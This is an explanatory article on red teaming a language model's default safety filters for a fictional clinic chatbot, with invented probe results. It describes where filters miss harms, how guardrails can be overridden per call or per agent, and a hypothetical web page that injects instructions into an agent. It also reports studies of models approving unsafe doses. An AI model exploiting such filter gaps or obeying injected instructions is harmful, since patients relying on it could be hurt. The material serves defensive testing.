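# Testing a base language model for gaps in its default safety filters, and using the failures to improve it

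## The purpose of the test and the meaning of "base model"

Most companies that offer a chatbot or a writing assistant pay a provider for access to a language model rather than training their own. The model comes with safety training and filters that the provider made for its customers in general. Red teaming means deliberately probing such a system, by hand or with a program, to find harmful behaviour. A company that red teams the model it builds on learns which harms the default protections miss for its own users, and can use the failures to improve the filters, the product or the model itself.

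A fictional clinic, whose figures are also invented, has a patient-information chatbot on its website. The chatbot runs on a commercial model with the provider's default filters and draws on the clinic's own leaflets. A patient writes that her blood pressure is still high and asks whether she can take two of her tablets tonight instead of one. The chatbot replies, in a friendly and assured tone, that doubling the dose is fine. It does not ask about her other medicines or suggest that she call the clinic. The advice could make her faint, or worse, but the default filters don't block it because they cover hatred, sexual content, violence, self-harm and a few other categories, none of which includes politely worded advice about tablets.

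Real models give answers like this. In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 230 consumer questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen, five times each. For 114 of the questions, the correct answer under the dosing rules was no, and the models approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of those prohibited doses. GPT-4o-mini approved taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day, which is within the daily maximum of 4,000 mg but double the single-dose limit. When asked to rate their own confidence, the models gave only modestly lower ratings to wrong answers than to right ones. The study covers adult use of two over-the-counter drugs, so it gives no failure rate for blood-pressure tablets, but the kind of error is the same.

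### The parts of the system and the path of a request

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. During pre-training, its developer feeds it web pages, textbooks, papers and code, and adjusts its parameters to maximize the probability it gives each token based on the tokens before it. This objective does not reward truth or safety. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) points out that a model at this stage reproduces whatever patterns were in its training text, including misinformation and abuse.

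Post-training turns the predictor into a model that follows instructions. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) describes the usual order. The developer first trains the model on pairs of an instruction and a target response, again by next-token prediction, but counts only the errors in the response. The developer then uses instructions with two responses each, one preferred and one rejected, and trains the model to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. A common variant trains a separate reward model on ranked comparisons to score responses, then uses reinforcement learning to shift the language model towards responses that score well. Safety post-training is the part of this process that teaches the model to decline harmful requests or handle them with care. Its effects are stored in the model's parameters, so they are copied along with the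 model.

A safety filter is a classifier outside the model, often a smaller model itself, that scans inputs or outputs and flags or blocks them. The system message contains the developer's standing instructions, which the application places before the user's text. A clinic's system message, for example, might tell the model to answer only from the clinic's leaflets and to refer urgent cases to the telephone line. The application is the whole product around the model: the instructions, the documents, any tools the model can use, and the page where the user types.

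When she presses send, the clinic's application combines her question with the system message and a leaflet, and sends them to the provider's API, the interface through which one program calls another. On Microsoft's Azure cloud service, classifiers check this prompt first, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. If they flag it at a severity that the settings block, the call fails with an error. Otherwise the model writes an answer, and classifiers check that too. If they block the answer, the application normally receives a code indicating this instead of the text. However, if the filtering system is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and the only sign is an error entry in the response. The "default" filters are the standard configuration that Microsoft applies to all models except audio models, and they stay in force until the customer changes them.

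The question about the tablets gets through every stage. The prompt contains nothing hateful or violent. The model answers when it should have declined or asked for more information, the output classifiers find nothing that fits their categories, and the clinic's software adds no check.

### Two senses of "base model"

Before the clinic's staff begin, they need to agree on what they are testing, and the usual term, "base model", is ambiguous. Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications*, a guide for companies that build on such models, lists the "base model with its safety system in place" as one thing to test, usually through an API. Elsewhere Microsoft gives GPT-4 as an example of a base model and Security Copilot, a product that runs on GPT-4, as an example of an application. In this sense, a base model has completed all its post-training and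 has filters around it.

Researchers often mean something close to the opposite. Chan and colleagues reserve the term for models that have had only pre-training. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) defines base models as those not optimised for following instructions or for safety. Other uses fall in between. In *Medical Red Teaming Protocol of Language Models*, Corbeil, Kim and colleagues (2025) call Phi-3.5-mini-instruct a base model because it was the starting point for the medical models they tested, although it already had instruction and safety training. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Red Teaming* (2023), in its account of the Bing Chat tests, uses "base model" for a model with no additional mitigations, and so without the safety system that Microsoft's guide includes.

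From here on, *base model* is used as in the guide, to mean the language model on which a company builds its application, accessed through the model's API with its safety system in place. The *raw model* is the model as its developer supplies it, with safety post-training but without the filters and other mitigations that a platform or an application adds. A *mitigation* is any measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm. A *pretrained-only* model has had no post-training.

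Mixing these up can ruin a test report. Suppose the clinic's tester downloads an open model whose name ends in "Base" and runs the patients' questions through it in the usual chat format. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that one such model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, produced gibberish in that format because the pretrained-only version could not parse the special markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Plain text without the markers gets readable output, but that output is hard to interpret. Chan and colleagues give the example of a textbook that prints a wrong answer and then explains the mistake. A pretrained-only model can continue an exam question the same way, with the wrong answer first, because that is also a likely piece of text. A dangerous dose in such output would therefore reveal very little about what the clinic's chatbot tells patients.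 The tester could not make this mistake with some models, such as Phi-4, whose developer withheld the pretrained-only version because of safety concerns, as *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) notes.

Confusing the base model with the raw model is a subtler error and probably a more common one. The provider's filters would have stopped some of the failures counted on the raw model, so the figure is too high for the product. A low figure measured through the API may be due entirely to a filter, and in that case it will not hold if someone later loosens the setting. Microsoft therefore asks testers to report which endpoint (the address they sent requests to) they used.

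### What the test is for

The first of the three aims that Microsoft's guide gives customers is to test the base model and see whether the existing safety systems have gaps, given the context of the application. The tablet answer is one such gap. To find gaps like it, the clinic would ask which answers could hurt a patient, then check whether anything in the provider's system would stop them.

The second aim is to find and reduce shortcomings in the default filters or other mitigations. A filter can lack the right category, as in the tablet case, or have the category but miss a particular example. It can also block a harmless request, which is called over-refusal. For example, if a patient messages a clinic's system about a lump in her breast and the sexual-content filter blocks the message, she doesn't get information she needs.

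The third aim is to report failures to whoever can make improvements. The clinic can make some improvements itself, in its system message or the design of the page. Others need the provider, which may not learn of the failures on its own. Microsoft states that it does not use customers' prompts or completions to improve the filtering system without their consent, so a failure that the clinic keeps in its own files may never lead to a better filter.

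Microsoft warns in the same guide that red teaming does not replace systematic measurement. The tablet answer shows that the chatbot can approve a double dose, but not whether it does so once in ten such questions or once in ten thousand.

### Why the provider's own tests are not enough

Microsoft has red teamed its models and built filters for them, but it still tells customers to test because, it says, the context of each application is unique. What counts as harm varies with context. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares several standards. AILuminate, a general safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, accepts specialised advice if it comes with a disclaimer. Gehrmann and colleagues, who work at the financial data company Bloomberg, treat medical advice as probably irrelevant or off limits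 in their own list of risks for financial firms. Corbeil and colleagues, who wrote safety policies from the patient's point of view, do not allow a model to recommend specific dosages. The tablet answer, with a disclaimer, could therefore pass the first standard but would fail the other two. A provider that serves banks, schools and clinics with the same model has to settle on a general standard.

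The clinic also changes the model's behaviour through the material it adds. When Kousar and colleagues placed a sheet of drug facts before each question, accuracy rose for all eight models, but six became worse at recognising questions that left out information needed for an answer. GPT-5.4-mini recognised 69.0% of these questions without the sheet and 33.3% with it (there were only 42 of them), and its approvals of prohibited doses rose from 22.8% to 28.9%. The clinic's leaflets could have a similar effect, or none. The provider has never seen the model used with these leaflets, so its tests cannot show which.

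Filters have a similar problem with subjects their makers didn't train them on. Gehrmann and colleagues ran four open-source filters, at default settings, on material that testers had collected from financial applications. The filters caught 7% to 22% of the unsafe queries and 1% to 12% of the unsafe outputs. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, found that Microsoft's Azure Content Safety filter flagged no more than about 13% of the violating examples in any of eight domains. Neither study covered medical applications, and makers may have improved their filters since. But these results make it unwise for a clinic to assume that a general filter will catch what matters in its field.

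The provider's testing is still needed because it deals with dangers that all customers share and spares the clinic from starting with an untested model.

### From security testing to ordinary questions

The term "red teaming" comes from information security, where a red team attacks an organisation's systems on its behalf to find weaknesses before real attackers do. Microsoft officially set up its AI Red Team in 2018. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), the team at first looked mainly for traditional security flaws and for evasion attacks on older machine-learning models, in which an attacker alters an input so that the model misclassifies it. The work widened with language models, because the text they produce can itself do harm. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* separates security red teaming, which covers things like confidentiality and system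 integrity, from content-based red teaming, which looks for unsafe or unwanted output.

NVIDIA defines content-based red teaming as a test of behaviour "under adversarial manipulation". That definition would exclude the clinic's patient, who was not trying to trick the model. Microsoft's *What is AI red teaming?* defines the work more widely, to include failures that arise with benign users as well as malicious ones. The wider definition is clearly better for a clinic, since most of its users are patients who just want an answer.

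There is evidence that such users get harmful answers without any manipulation. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) tested four public chatbots on 222 questions like those people type into a search engine, such as how to get rid of a headache or treat a baby with a high fever. Physicians who did not know which chatbot wrote each answer rated 5% to 13% of the answers unsafe, depending on the chatbot. Only one physician judged each answer, and almost all the answers date from late 2024, so the percentages describe models that providers have since replaced. In a narrower study of diabetic nerve pain, *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, raters classed 28 of 300 answers as unsafe or potentially unsafe, and six of those as major.

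The clinic first finds out what the defaults cover. Its testers then examine the base model and the application separately, using probes (single inputs or conversations) designed around the clinic's patients and risks. They estimate how often a probe leads to a failure, meaning an output that is harmful under the clinic's definitions, and report the failures to the people who can fix them. Those people repair the filters, the instructions or the product, or retrain the model. The testers then rerun the probes that led to failures, along with new ones.

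## What default safety filters cover and what they leave open

Before writing probes, the clinic's testers need to know what the provider's filters detect, which text they check, and how severe harmful content must be before they block it. Suppose the clinic gets its model through Azure. Microsoft's published defaults for text models there mainly cover four categories of harmful content. As Microsoft defines them, "hate and fairness" covers attacks on people for their race, religion, disability and similar attributes, and "sexual" covers everything from vulgar language to child abuse. "Violence" covers weapons and acts meant to injure or kill, and "self-harm" covers deliberate injury to oneself, including eating disorders. Classifiers rate both the patient's message and the model's answer in each category as safe, low, medium or high in severity, and the default setting blocks medium and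 high.

Other classifiers give a yes or no instead of a level. One checks prompts for attempts to make the model ignore its instructions, for example by giving it a persona with no rules. Two more check answers for protected material, which includes known texts such as song lyrics and code from public repositories. Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, a guide to the older version of its Foundry platform, lists three more checks, off by default, that customers can turn on.

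| Check | What it scans | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, sexual, violence, self-harm | Prompts and answers | Blocks medium and high |
| Prompt attacks by the user | Prompts | On |
| Protected text and code | Answers | On |
| Instructions hidden in documents | Documents in the prompt | Off |
| Groundedness (does the answer match its sources?) | Answers | Off |
| Personal information | Answers | Off |

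All three checks that are off by default would be useful to a clinic that feeds leaflets to its chatbot and handles patients' details.

### From a severity level to a block

If we number the levels from 0 for safe to 3 for high, the filter blocks any text whose rating is at or above the threshold. The default threshold is 2 (medium), so text rated low gets through. A lower threshold makes the filter stricter. At 1, it also blocks text rated low. IBM's *Filtering foundation model content with AI guardrails* applies the same logic to a filter that scores text from 0.0 to 1.0, and calls a threshold of 0.1 or 0.2 the safer choice.

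Parts of Microsoft's documentation reverse which filter settings are strictest. In June 2026, Microsoft's overview of guardrails (its name for a set of filter settings) still described the Low setting as flagging content "at low severity and above" and, in the same line, as "Least restrictive". It called High the most restrictive, although High flags only the most severe content. The older guide correctly calls the setting that blocks low, medium and high severity content the strictest. The portal's wording may have contributed to the confusion. In Microsoft's training exercise *Apply content filters to prevent the output of harmful content*, learners raise the threshold for hate to the "Highest blocking level", which sounds like it refers to the amount of blocking rather than the severity of the text.

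This mix-up can lead customers to choose the wrong settings. Microsoft advises them to start restrictive, with "higher severity thresholds", and then adjust downward. A clinic that followed this literally would start with a permissive filter that blocks only the most severe content.

A tester can settle the question with graded samples, which are short texts of known severity. Azure can return annotations with each response that give the severity in every category, even for text that the filter let through. The tester finds one text that Azure rates low, one medium and one high, sends all three under each setting on a test deployment, and notes which of them the filter blocks. If the rule above is right, the results will look like this:

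| Setting | Low sample | Medium sample | High sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Medium (default) | Passes | Blocked | Blocked |
| High | Passes | Passes | Blocked |

The "least restrictive" label would be correct if the Low setting let the low and medium samples through. That seems unlikely, because a comment in Microsoft's sample code describes the middle row exactly.

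Customers can set the thresholds for prompts and answers separately, so the tester has to check both. To test the answer filter alone, she can set the prompt threshold to High and the answer threshold to Low, then ask the model to repeat the low-rated sample. The prompt filter will let the request through, so any block must come from the answer filter.

A tester also has to distinguish a block by the filter from a refusal by the model. Microsoft's exercise includes a request for an offensive joke about Scotsmen, which the model may decline because of its training even though the filter may not block it. On Azure, a block shows up as an error or a special code in the response, while an apology in ordinary text comes from the model. A tester who counts both as blocks will overestimate how much the filter catches, and may be surprised when a new version of the model tells jokes that the old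 one declined to tell.

### Defaults at other providers

According to Google's *Safety settings*, the Gemini API's adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. These filters cover harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and attempts to bypass the filters. Google cites the models' "inherent safety" as the reason for leaving them off. With the filters off, a customer who changes nothing relies mostly on safety post-training. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists protections that customers cannot turn off, including those against child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, and notes that Google always blocks answers that expose sensitive personal data such as national ID numbers.

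Google does not include self-harm among the examples, but places it in the adjustable "dangerous content" category. If the clinic moved its chatbot from Azure to Gemini without changing any settings, the chatbot would gain a check on personal data and probably lose its self-harm filter. The clinic could not detect either change from the chatbot's ordinary replies.

Google's thresholds also differ from Azure's in what they measure. The Gemini API blocks text based on how likely it is to be unsafe, however severe the harm would be. On Google Cloud, which offers the same models to businesses, the filters give each text a probability score and a severity score. By default, they block a text if either score reaches the threshold, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*. Because "medium" can mean moderately severe at one provider and moderately likely at another, a clinic can't copy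 its settings across.

Google's Cloud guide lists OFF as the default for newer models, but a code example further down still marks blocking at medium and above as the default. Graded samples would resolve this too, but a filter set to OFF returns no ratings. The BLOCK_NONE setting lets everything through and still returns ratings, although Google does not make it available to every Google Cloud customer.

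OpenAI offers moderation as a service that an application can call. *Naïve Exposure of Generative AI Capabilities Undermines Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes an endpoint that takes a text and returns a flag and a score for each category. The clinic's software would have to send each message and answer to the endpoint and decide what to do with the result, because the score alone doesn't block anything. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (2025) classes Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, along with the OpenAI and Azure services, as fast filters built on pre-trained classifiers. Before buying a model through Bedrock or directly from Anthropic, the clinic should find out which classifiers run automatically, which ones it has to attach, and whether the response shows that a classifier ran.

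With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the clinic would get the safety training but would have to install a filter separately. *AprielGuard* (2025) lists several filter models, including Llama Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and gpt-oss-safeguard. A hosting platform may supply a filter instead. When customers run text models from Microsoft's catalogue as a "serverless" service, Microsoft filters them at its medium threshold, but it warns that filtering is unavailable for certain model types. Whether a model has a filter can therefore depend on where the clinic runs it.

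### The kinds of gap

No threshold would stop the answer about the blood-pressure tablets, because it fits none of Azure's categories. Other classification schemes do include this kind of harm. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested filters using 13 categories, including "unqualified professional advice" and "misinformation". Azure's closest equivalent is the groundedness check, which compares an answer with its source material. If the clinic's leaflet tells patients to take one tablet, that check might catch an answer that approves two. But the clinic would have to turn it on and mark the leaflet as a document within the prompt. Microsoft offers the check only for answers that stream to the user as the model writes them, and not for agents (applications in which the model can use tools).

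Harmful text can also belong to a filtered category but fall below the threshold for blocking. Microsoft's self-harm scale rates instructions for "drastic and unhealthy weight loss" as low, so the default lets them through. A teenager who asked the clinic's chatbot for the fastest way to lose ten kilos could get a starvation diet. Lowering the threshold would block that answer, but it would also block some of the messages that most need a reply from a clinic. The low level of the same scale includes people who describe their own self-harm and seek professional help, and the low level of the sexual scale includes "medical prescriptions and diagnosis".

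In an ordinary Azure chat, the four harm classifiers check only the latest user message and the model's answer. Suppose a patient writes that she wants everything to stop, and two messages later asks how many sleeping tablets come in a box. The filter rated the first message when she sent it, but it rates the later question without that context, so the question appears harmless.

Agents have more points at which text enters and leaves. If the clinic built a booking agent that looked up pharmacies' opening hours, a web page could contain hidden instructions to send patients to a fraudulent shop. Microsoft's classifier for such document attacks can scan what a tool returns, but only if the guardrail includes a control for that point. Scanning tool calls and tool responses is still a preview feature. Microsoft estimates that each point scanned adds roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds, so a developer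 who wants a faster chatbot has a reason to leave some out.

Language coverage is another gap, and a clinic in a large city would soon encounter it. Microsoft trained and tested its four harm classifiers in English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It says they can work in many other languages but quality may vary, and tells customers to do their own testing. If a patient writes in Polish that he plans to hurt himself, the clinic doesn't know whether the classifier will rate the message correctly, even if the filter covers self-harm, has the right threshold and scans the message.

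Classifiers also make mistakes in languages they were trained on. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services with more than five million queries, found that they often rely on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. Such a classifier could flag a patient's reasonable question about whether black people need a different blood-pressure drug, yet pass a contemptuous answer that avoids those words. Choi and colleagues found a related weakness in some open filters, which flagged harmful prompts more often after the researchers disguised them with attack techniques. The researchers suspect that these filters had learned to recognise the techniques and missed the meaning of the prompts.

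Finally, someone may have switched the filter off or replaced its settings. On Azure, any customer can change the thresholds for the four harm categories, but turning the filters off requires Microsoft's approval. A developer can override the deployment's guardrail for a single call just by naming a different custom guardrail in the request header.

A similar rule applies to agents. An agent uses its model's guardrail until someone assigns it one of its own, which then fully replaces the model's. In Microsoft's example, the model has violence detection set to High, while the agent has it set to Low for user input and output and has no violence control for tool calls or tool responses. Azure then scans the user's messages and the final answer at Low and does not scan the tool traffic for violence. Low blocks more than High, so this agent is stricter than its model in conversation, although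 a reader who trusted the "least restrictive" label would think it was looser.

The clinic could easily do the reverse. Say the testers tighten the self-harm setting to Low on the model, and a colleague later builds the booking agent on the same model and assigns it Microsoft's default guardrail. The agent then blocks only medium- and high-severity self-harm content. The portal still shows Low for the model, and the clinic's test results for the model remain accurate, but patients who use the agent get the weaker setting. Microsoft recommends tailoring guardrails to each agent over using a single default, so overrides like this are likely to be common.

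### Independent comparisons

Comparing filters requires putting their outputs on one scale. Azure's content-safety service returns whole numbers from 0 to 7, Google's Model Armor returns whole numbers from 0 to 3, and OpenAI's moderation service returns a continuous score between 0 and 1. Lakera, a security company, uses five labels that run from "confident" to "unlikely". *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of filters in Southeast Asian languages, converts all of these to numbers between 0 and 1. The conversion is convenient, but it treats a severity rating from Azure as equivalent to a confidence rating from Lakera.

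Choi and colleagues' test is the closest to the clinic's problem. It has 2,275 items, 771 of them medical. The team, from the Korean university KAIST and KakaoBank, collected technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful prompts around them. An older, more compliant model supplied harmful answers. The researchers then measured how well each filter separated harmful items from harmless ones, using the F1 score. F1 combines precision (*P*), the share of flagged items that really are harmful, with recall (*R*), the share of harmful items that the filter flags:

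F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

On the medical items, Azure's filter scored 21.7% for prompts and 4.9% for answers, and OpenAI's scored 1.0% and 2.0%. If every flag Azure raised was correct, its scores correspond to catching about 12% of the harmful prompts and between 2% and 3% of the harmful answers. Open filter models did far better. Llama Guard 3 scored 69.1% for prompts and 81.9% for answers, and the team's own model, ExpGuard, scored 91.2% and 86.2%.

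The test may overstate the difference. The team built ExpGuard itself and trained it on material produced by the same process as the test. Three language models assigned the labels, and experts checked only the financial ones. Most importantly, the test counts bad professional advice as harmful, which Azure's four categories aren't meant to cover. In the same study, Azure's filter scored 80.6% on prompts from a public benchmark that OpenAI made for its own moderation categories. This suggests much of the medical result comes from a missing category rather than a poor classifier. But the missing category can't be the whole explanation, because Azure scored only 5.3% on HarmBench, a general collection of harmful requests.

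Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) based *RealHarm* on real incidents instead of generated text. They reviewed more than 700 reports of chatbot failures and kept 68 well-documented conversations. They wrote a corrected version of each, in which the chatbot behaved properly, then ran both sets through ten moderation systems and, for comparison, general-purpose language models with written instructions.

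| System | Failures caught (of 68) | Corrected versions wrongly flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 | 12 |
| Azure, with its prompt-attack check | 33 | 1 |
| Lakera | 38 | 33 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| GPT-4o with instructions | 61 | 5 |

The counts are more reliable than the paper's percentages, because the figures labelled as false positive rates are actually the share of each system's flags that were wrong. Azure's result looks good, with almost half of the failures caught and one false alarm, but the scoring favored filters that handle one message at a time, as Azure's does. A conversation counted as caught if the filter flagged any message in it, including the user's, while for the corrected versions the researchers checked only the chatbot's messages. A filter could therefore get credit for flagging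 a user's rude message even if it missed the chatbot's bad answer.

More than a third of the incidents involved misinformation or fabrication. Le Jeune and colleagues, who work at the AI testing company Giskard, point out that a filter cannot recognise a false statement without access to reliable information. The clinic has this problem with the tablets. They also warn that 68 cases are too few for a quantitative benchmark, and because the cases came from public reports, embarrassing failures are probably over-represented compared with less visible ones.

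GPT-4o caught 61 of the failures when the researchers gave it their own list of hazards and asked it to consider the whole conversation. The comparison is not entirely fair, because GPT-4o had also drafted the corrected versions, and a large model costs more and takes longer to run than a small classifier. But the researchers' list included misinformation and poor guidance for vulnerable people, neither of which is a default category in Azure.

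## Testing the model and the application, with and without mitigations

Even without a filter, the model may refuse to give a harmful answer, and the clinic's leaflets and instructions may make its answers safer or less safe. To see what each part contributes, testers send the same probes to the raw model, the model with its default filters, and the application before and after the clinic adds its own mitigations. Since the probes stay the same, a change in the number of failures comes from what the testers added or removed, apart from some random variation in the model's answers.

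Suppose the fictional clinic's testers write 400 probes, each intended to draw out a harmful answer. Some ask openly for something dangerous, while others are as polite as the question about the tablets. The provider has let the clinic switch off the filters on a test deployment, which most customers can't do. At this point the application has its leaflets and a system message that sets the chatbot's tone and subject, but the clinic has added nothing specifically to prevent harm. The invented results are:

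| What the testers probe | Failures (of 400) | Rate | What the change from the row above shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw model | 60 | 15% | |
| Base model (raw model plus default filters) | 36 | 9% | What the provider's filters stop |
| Application before the clinic's mitigations | 44 | 11% | What the leaflets and instructions prevent or cause |
| Application after the clinic's mitigations | Not yet run | | What the clinic's repairs achieve |

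Microsoft recommends testing both the base model and the application, before and after mitigations. It suggests starting with the base model because the harms found there can guide the product's design. If the clinic tested only the application, it would find all 44 failures but couldn't tell which came from the provider's model. Testing only the base model would miss every failure caused by the clinic's own leaflets.

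### Bing Chat and GPT-4

Microsoft tested both the model and the application when it built Bing Chat, the chatbot for its search engine. According to *What is Red Teaming?*, a set of case studies from companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, Microsoft learned of OpenAI's GPT-4 in October 2022. More than 20 Microsoft specialists in fields such as law, policy, engineering and security tested the raw model without any mitigations from Microsoft. Their testing was open-ended, aimed at finding as many risks and kinds of failure as possible and deciding which needed further study or early mitigation. The group also gave a few national security specialists access to the model and interviewed them about the risks in their field.

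As Bing Chat matured, more than 50 specialists tested the product with its mitigations in place. In weekly sprints, they probed the highest-priority features and risks, recorded the results, and worked with the measurement and mitigation teams to plan those teams' next steps. They already had a list of risks from the work on the raw model, but they still found a series of new ones, and Microsoft changed its priorities to investigate them.

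Microsoft concluded that it needed to keep testing both the model and the products built on it. The case supports this, but less firmly than a controlled comparison would, because the product test involved more than twice as many people, who may have found some risks that were already present in the raw model. The published account doesn't name the new risks, so outsiders can't check. The clinic can avoid this uncertainty by running the probe behind each new failure on the raw model. If the raw model fails too, the earlier testers probably missed the problem; otherwise, the product is the more likely cause.

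OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022. It chose 41 people from fields including healthcare, law, chemistry and cybersecurity. They had access to early versions of the model and to versions with mitigations still in development. OpenAI reduced many of the risks they found through technical measures, usage policies and enforcement. It acknowledged that some risks remained and that the exercise was not a comprehensive evaluation.

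These exercises produced lists of risks but did not measure failure rates. To measure how common each problem was, Microsoft then used examples from the Bing Chat sprints as seeds for larger datasets. A fixed set like the clinic's 400 probes serves the same purpose and also lets testers work out how the filters and the model act together.

### How the filters and the model combine

With the default filters on, a probe ends in failure only if the input filter lets it through, the model answers harmfully, and the output filter misses the harmful answer. The failure rate is therefore:

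failure rate = P(input filter passes) × P(model answers harmfully, given passed) × P(output filter misses, given harmful)

P stands for probability, and "given" means that the calculation counts only the probes that got that far. In the clinic's run, the input filter blocks 140 of the 400 probes, so 260 reach the model. The model answers 45 of these harmfully, and the output filter misses 36 of the 45 harmful answers:

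260/400 × 45/260 × 36/45 = 0.65 × 0.173 × 0.80 = 0.09, or 9%

The input filter blocked 140 probes but prevented only 15 failures, because 60 probes failed on the raw model and 45 still drew harmful answers with the filter on. The model would have refused or safely handled the other 125 blocked probes without the filter. This assumes that the model answers each probe the same way every time, which real models don't always do. A supplier could truthfully advertise that the filter stops 35% of harmful probes, even though it prevents only 25% of the raw model's failures.

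The same overlap makes it misleading to test the parts separately and multiply the results. The raw model fails 15% of all 400 probes. Using that figure as the middle term of the formula gives 0.65 × 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.078, or 31 failures, but the clinic found 36. The difference arises because the input filter tends to block blatant requests that the model would also refuse, so the probes that get through are harder for the model. Of the probes that passed, 17.3% drew a harmful answer, compared with 10.7% of the blocked ones when the testers sent them to the raw model.

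The multiplication can also underestimate the filter. If the 140 blocked probes had included all 60 that the raw model fails, the filter would have prevented every failure, but the multiplication would still have predicted 31. A filter that blocks fewer probes can therefore be the better choice if it blocks the ones the model fails.

The 125 redundant blocks still have some value as a backup. If the provider replaces the model with a more compliant one, some of those probes may start to draw harmful answers, and only the input filter would stop them. The output filter is also a backup, but how many harmful answers it would catch is uncertain. If someone turned off the input filter, the extra 15 harmful answers would reach the output filter, and the base model would have between 36 and 51 failures, depending on how many of the 15 the filter caught.

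### Telling a block from a refusal

The testers can do these calculations only if they record what stopped each probe. In the base-model run, 364 probes ended without a failure. The input filter blocked 140 of them, the output filter blocked 9 harmful answers, and the model refused or safely handled the remaining 215. A developer may well show the patient the same apology in all of these cases.

The API's responses are easier to tell apart because blocks are marked with a code. According to Microsoft, Azure returns the error code "400 Bad Request" when it classifies a prompt as unsafe. A badly formed request can produce the same code, so the tester has to check that the error details name the content filter. When Azure blocks an answer, the response's "finish_reason" field has the value "content_filter", and Microsoft advises developers to check this field.

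Some cases fit neither pattern. If Azure's filtering system was down and the request went through unfiltered, the result belongs with the raw model's results. Some classifiers redirect a request instead of blocking it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, when a classifier in Anthropic's products flags a request to that model, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. A tester who didn't log which model answered could mistake a refusal from Opus 4.8 for one from Fable 5.1.

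Testers should also send harmless probes through the same configurations, since every layer can block too much. In a Microsoft training exercise, learners ask "What should I do if I cut myself?" under the default filter and again under a stricter one. Under the default filter, the model gives suitable advice, but the stricter filter may treat the question as a reference to self-harm and block it. Blocking first-aid questions would be a serious fault for a clinic, and testers would miss it if they used only harmful probes.

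### What the application adds

The clinic's application has the same filters as the base model but fails on 44 probes, eight more. That difference conceals two larger changes, which become visible when the testers match the results probe by probe:

| | Application fails | Application does not fail |
|---|---|---|
| Base model fails | 30 | 6 |
| Base model does not fail | 14 | 350 |

The application prevented six of the base model's failures, perhaps because a leaflet gave the model the correct dose. It also caused 14 new ones through its documents and instructions. A leaflet might say that patients who miss a tablet in the morning can take it later the same day, and the model might give this advice to a patient who has already taken hers. An instruction to be brief and reassuring might lead the model to leave out a question about other medicines. Kousar and colleagues' drug-fact sheets also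 had mixed effects.

To separate the causes, the testers can run the 14 probes again without the leaflets, and then with the leaflets but without the system message. If a failure disappears in one of these runs, the part they removed probably caused it. The testers should also record the six prevented failures, because they could return if the clinic rewrites the leaflet that prevented them.

Microsoft advises testing the application on the production interface as much as possible because this is closest to real use. It asks testers who used another endpoint to consider repeating their tests on the production interface. The interface can change the result in ways an API test would miss. The clinic's test script might send each probe as a new conversation, while the website includes the patient's earlier messages. The page might cut off the end of a long answer, including a last line telling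 the patient to phone the clinic. A developer might have connected the website to a different deployment with looser filters. Because the interface hides the API's codes, the testers note when they sent each probe and look up the matching entry in the server's log.

The clinic's booking agent needs its own test run even if it shares a guardrail with the chatbot's model. According to Microsoft, a control that agents don't support, such as the groundedness check, still works for the model but has no effect on the agent.

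### Current models with and without safeguards

In September 2026, Anthropic published results from testing Claude Fable 5.1 through the API without a system message, and in its chat application, claude.ai, with a nearly final version of that application's system message. Anthropic left out its production classifiers both times, so the comparison shows the effect of the application's instructions without those filters.

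| Test | API, no system message | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests, harmless responses | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Single harmless requests, refusals | 0% | 0.34% |
| Conversations about suicide and self-harm, appropriate responses | 60% | 94% |
| Conversations about child safety, appropriate responses | 84% | 100% |
| Conversations about elections, appropriate responses | 90% | 88% |

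For the conversation tests, Anthropic's policy experts wrote a persona, aims and tactics for a simulated user, and another Claude model wrote that user's messages. Anthropic gives wide margins of error for these tests, up to 14 percentage points either way in the self-harm test on the API. The gain in that test is large enough to be clear despite the margin. The small drop on elections is well within the margins, so the system message had no measurable benefit on that subject. The system message also made the model refuse slightly more harmless requests.

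The single-request results are a good reason to test the model as well as the product. On the API, harmful responses rose from 3.06% with the earlier Claude Fable 5 to 5.33% with Fable 5.1. On claude.ai, they went from 0.46% to 0.47%, so someone who tested only the finished application would have seen almost no change. A company that builds on the API doesn't get claude.ai's system message, and could be exposed to the whole increase if it doesn't write its own. Anthropic encourages those developers to add comparable safeguards, particularly where users may be in distress.

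Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and another recent model, Claude Opus 5, came from requests about illegal drugs. In one scenario, the model declined to give an injection dose but then described in detail how to inject more safely. Anthropic says it grades such answers strictly, and many of them discouraged drug use. Before comparing its rates with Anthropic's, the clinic would have to decide whether these answers count as failures under its own harm definitions.

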